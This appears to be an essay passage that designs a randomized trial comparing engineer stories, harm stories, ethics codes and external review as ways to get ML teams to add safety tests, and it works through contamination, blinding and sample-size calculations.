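A trial could settle most of the questions about engineer stories. The organisers would give research teams different things to read, wait six months and check whose models had changed. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments on responsible AI work, so the organisers would have to borrow most of their methods from medicine and education.

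### Five things to compare

The organisers would randomly assign each team to one of five groups. Four groups would spend twenty minutes reading, each with a different text: an engineer story, a harm story, a code of ethics, or an unrelated technical article, such as one on training models faster. Teams in the fifth group would have to let an outside reviewer examine their tests before release. The reviewer could ask for another test and hold the model back until the team had run it.

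The technical article is needed because taking part in a study can make people more careful whatever they read. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) tested an hour-long course about stereotypes on 3,016 employees of a global organisation. To deal with the same problem, they gave the comparison group a course in the same style on active listening and psychological safety (roughly, feeling able to speak up). That comparison course would be a bad choice here because it might itself lead people to raise concerns.

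Comparing the engineer story with the technical article would show whether handing out the story has an effect. But readers of the story also learn about a danger, which could explain the effect without the engineer. To test whether the engineer matters, the organisers have to compare the engineer story with a harm story about the same danger.

Suppose a medical program gave a child the wrong dose, and a developer then found the gap in the tests and closed it. The engineer version of the story would follow the developer. The harm version would follow the child's family and mention that the next release included a test on children's doses, without saying who wrote it. If only the engineer version mentioned the new test, its readers might do better simply because they had learned a remedy. The two versions should also be equally long, as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where both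 kinds of story were about 175 words long. Each team would read only one kind of text, which avoids the order problem in that experiment, where everyone first did the task without stories.

One pair of stories is not enough, since the engineer version might have a larger effect only because it was better written. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that experimenters who don't sample a range of materials may not be testing what they think they are. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, recommends choosing materials mainly to rule out rival explanations rather than to make them typical. The organisers could write ten matched pairs and publish the result for each. With 35 readers per story, they couldn't tell which pair worked best, but they would notice if one pair produced the whole effect.

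The other comparisons are less controlled. A code of ethics differs from a story in content, style and authority, and a review takes longer than reading a story and carries a penalty. A laboratory director could learn from these comparisons which option to adopt, but not why it worked.

### Why whole teams

Two people at neighbouring desks who read different things may talk about them over lunch. If one of them adds a test on children's doses to code they share, the other's model gets the test too. Trial designers call this contamination, and it makes the arms look more alike than they should. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found 23 mental health trials that had measured contamination as yes or no. In the median trial, 13 percent of the comparison group had received the treatment.

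Putting whole teams in the same arm prevents most contamination but requires more participants. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, thinks researchers do this too readily. By his figures, 15 percent contamination raises the number of participants needed by about 41 percent, almost exactly the increase that randomising teams of five would require under the assumptions below. If fewer than 15 percent of the comparison group were likely to hear the story from a colleague, randomising individuals would require fewer participants. Randomising whole teams still seems better here, because teammates share code as well as talk to each other, and a review applies to everyone working on a release.

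People should agree to take part before anyone knows which group their team will be in. Torgerson describes a trial of counselling against heart disease in which nearly twice as many people joined the comparison group as the counselling group, and those who accepted counselling were already less likely to smoke. A similar trial of reviews could end up with only the teams that didn't mind being reviewed. Magill and colleagues examined 93 trials that randomised whole groups, and only 23 had clearly obtained consent before randomising.

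### What would count as a change

At the start, each participant would name one of their projects that they expected to release within six months and provide a copy of its existing tests and release terms. The main outcome would be whether they had added a safety test or a release limit to the project within those six months.

The organisers would have to decide in advance what counts as a test or a limit. A test might count if it looks for ways the model could hurt someone and its results are dated before the release. A limit might count if users run into it, such as a block on dosing questions. A completed form would not count, nor would a new sentence in the terms telling parents to consult a doctor.

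Two ML engineers could compare the copies from before and after, once the organisers had removed anything that showed which arm they came from. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled medical studies in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others did not. Those who knew probably overstated its benefits. A bias of the same size would make a story with no effect appear to raise the share of people making a change from 15 percent to about 17.

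Secondary outcomes would measure the steps between reading and acting. Two weeks after the reading, participants could comment on a report about someone else's model that leaves out an age group, then say how serious the omission is and whether they would delay a release over it. Since these questions might prompt people to check their own models, only a random quarter of the teams in each arm should get them. The organisers should also record delays and whether the extra tests found anything, to count false alarms.

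### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 15 percent of people who read the technical article make a change, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 25 percent. They choose a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, so if the story did nothing they would have a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a difference in either direction. They also want 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula. Without any allowance for teams, it works out as:

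People per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.15)²

= 7.85 × 0.315 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 247

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the rise. Rounding up gives about 250 people per arm.

Teammates tend to behave alike, so five people from one team tell us less than five strangers would. The intraclass correlation measures this likeness, from 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they always do the same thing. The organisers therefore multiply the sample size by the design effect, which is 1 + (team size − 1) × the correlation. For teams of five and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. Each arm then needs 250 × 1.4 = 350 people, or 70 teams, and five arms need 1,750 people.

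A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.2, though the full range is very wide. The table shows how much depends on the correlation.

| Correlation within teams | Design effect | People per arm | Teams per arm | People in five arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 250 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 350 | 70 | 1,750 |
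| 0.2 | 1.8 | 450 | 90 | 2,250 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1,250 | 250 | 6,250 |

The last row describes a real danger. If all five members of a team work on the same medicines model, one new test changes the result for all of them, and the team counts as a single observation. Participants should therefore each name their own projects. This works better for a university group whose students each write their own papers than for a company team with one product.

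The 15 percent baseline is only a placeholder. It comes from interviewees who told Gates that a conversation had led them to do something new at work, so it describes people after an intervention rather than people who had none. It is also based on a single yes-or-no question sent by email, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. If 40 percent of researchers would add a safety test anyway, detecting a rise to 50 percent would take about 385 people per arm, even before the allowance for teams.

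The most important comparison, between the engineer story and the harm story, is harder to test. If the harm story also raises the share, to 20 percent, the engineer story is only five points ahead, and detecting that gap would take about 1,530 people in each arm. A trial meant mainly to find out whether the engineer matters should therefore have only these two arms. With all 1,750 people split between them, it could detect a gap of about six and a half points.

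Making several comparisons also raises the probability that at least one will appear to succeed by chance. Wason, Stecher and Mander (2014) describe statisticians' disagreement about when to correct for this in *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*. In *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue that trials of distinct treatments with a shared comparison group should not have to. But if the organisers plan to announce whichever of the four alternatives beats the technical article, they should correct. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by four, which raises the total sample to about 2,475 people. Either way, the organisers should publish their choice before recruiting anyone.

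### A cheaper version

A lecturer with 120 students could run a smaller trial modelled on *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), which assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read an article and held a 50-minute discussion, so they put similar effort into different topics. The researchers then looked at what the students bought with their campus meal cards. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, meat's share of spending fell from 52 to 45 percent among the students who had studied the ethics of eating it.

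In an ML course, half the students could read an engineer story and half a harm story just before a graded assignment. The assignment would be to build a small model that answers questions about medicines, using data that leave out children. Cowgill and colleagues checked their engineers' algorithms with pairs of job applicants who differed only in gender. A grader could run a similar check here by changing only the patient's age. The outcome would be whether the student had tested how the model handles age, blocked questions about children or warned the user.

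A trial could randomise individual students instead of groups. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* used simulations to show that this usually gives a trial more power, even when some students in the control group are exposed to the intervention.

With 60 students per arm, the lecturer could reliably detect a rise from 15 percent to about 37 percent, which is much more than anyone should expect from a short story. If the true rise were ten points, the trial would fail to detect it about seven times out of ten. Repeating the trial for four years with the same materials would give 240 students per arm, close to the 247 in the calculation, provided that later students hadn't heard about it from earlier ones. Even then, the lecturer would not learn whether the effect lasts. Nor would the lecturer learn whether a manager would accept a delay, because students have no managers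 and no product to release.

A single laboratory is too small for any such comparison, but it could replace the placeholder with a rate from its own projects. If six of its last 40 projects had gained a safety test in the six months before release, the rate would also be 15 percent, with a margin of error from about 7 to 29 percent.

### How a trial could mislead

Most researchers would not take part. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5 percent of the conference authors invited to the interviews responded. At a 5 percent response rate, the organisers would have to write to 7,000 team leaders to recruit 350 teams. Chang and colleagues recruited 3,016 of 10,983 employees, or about 27 percent, because the employer sent the invitations.

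The course improved attitudes towards women, but it had no significant overall effect on how many women employees chose to mentor or nominated for recognition. The clearest change in behaviour came from women in the United States, who were already among the most supportive. If stories work in the same way, a trial whose volunteers mostly care about safety already could find a real effect that would not appear among less interested researchers. The organisers should therefore advertise the trial as a study of how people build models, as Nahar and colleagues did with ML evaluation, measure each person's interest in safety before randomising, and report the results for the less interested separately.

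Participants may also try to please the organisers. Chang and colleagues avoided this by using ordinary company programmes that were not visibly connected to the course, and Scientific American reports that Schwitzgebel's students did not know anyone was looking at their purchases. ML researchers have to hand over their code, so they will know someone is looking at it. Participants can also guess what the organisers hope to see more easily from an engineer story than from a technical article. It is nearly as easy to guess from the harm story if that story mentions the same remedy, which is another reason to trust the comparison between the two stories more than the others.

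Counting paperwork would favor the review arm, so assessors should run a sample of the new tests to check whether a dangerous model would fail them.

Managers may undo a change after the six months end. The organisers should check again after a year and separately count the tests and limits still in place. They should also ask for dated messages in which participants proposed a change that someone refused. Otherwise a story that led to 40 rejected proposals would look the same as one that nobody took seriously.

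### Reading the results

| Result | What it would probably mean |
|---|---|
| Engineer story beats harm story, and both beat the technical article | The engineer adds something, so true cases are worth collecting |
| The two stories do equally well and beat the technical article | Learning about the danger is what helps, and invented harm stories may do |
| Harm story beats engineer story | Readers may assume that someone else will catch the problem, or fear the engineer's fate |
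| Stories improve noticing or intentions but change no projects | The obstacle is time, authority or incentives |
| Stories lead to more proposals but no more lasting changes | Managers are the ones to persuade |
| Only the review changes projects | Reading is not enough, and money is better spent on good reviewers |
| No arm differs from the technical article | Any effect is probably too small for this trial to detect |

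Only a direct comparison can show whether the engineer story is better than the harm story. The first two rows can't show this, even if the engineer story significantly beats the technical article and the harm story narrowly fails to. Nor would a tie between the two stories show that they are equally effective. With 350 people per arm and 20 percent making a change in both, the engineer story could still be about seven points better or worse than the harm story.
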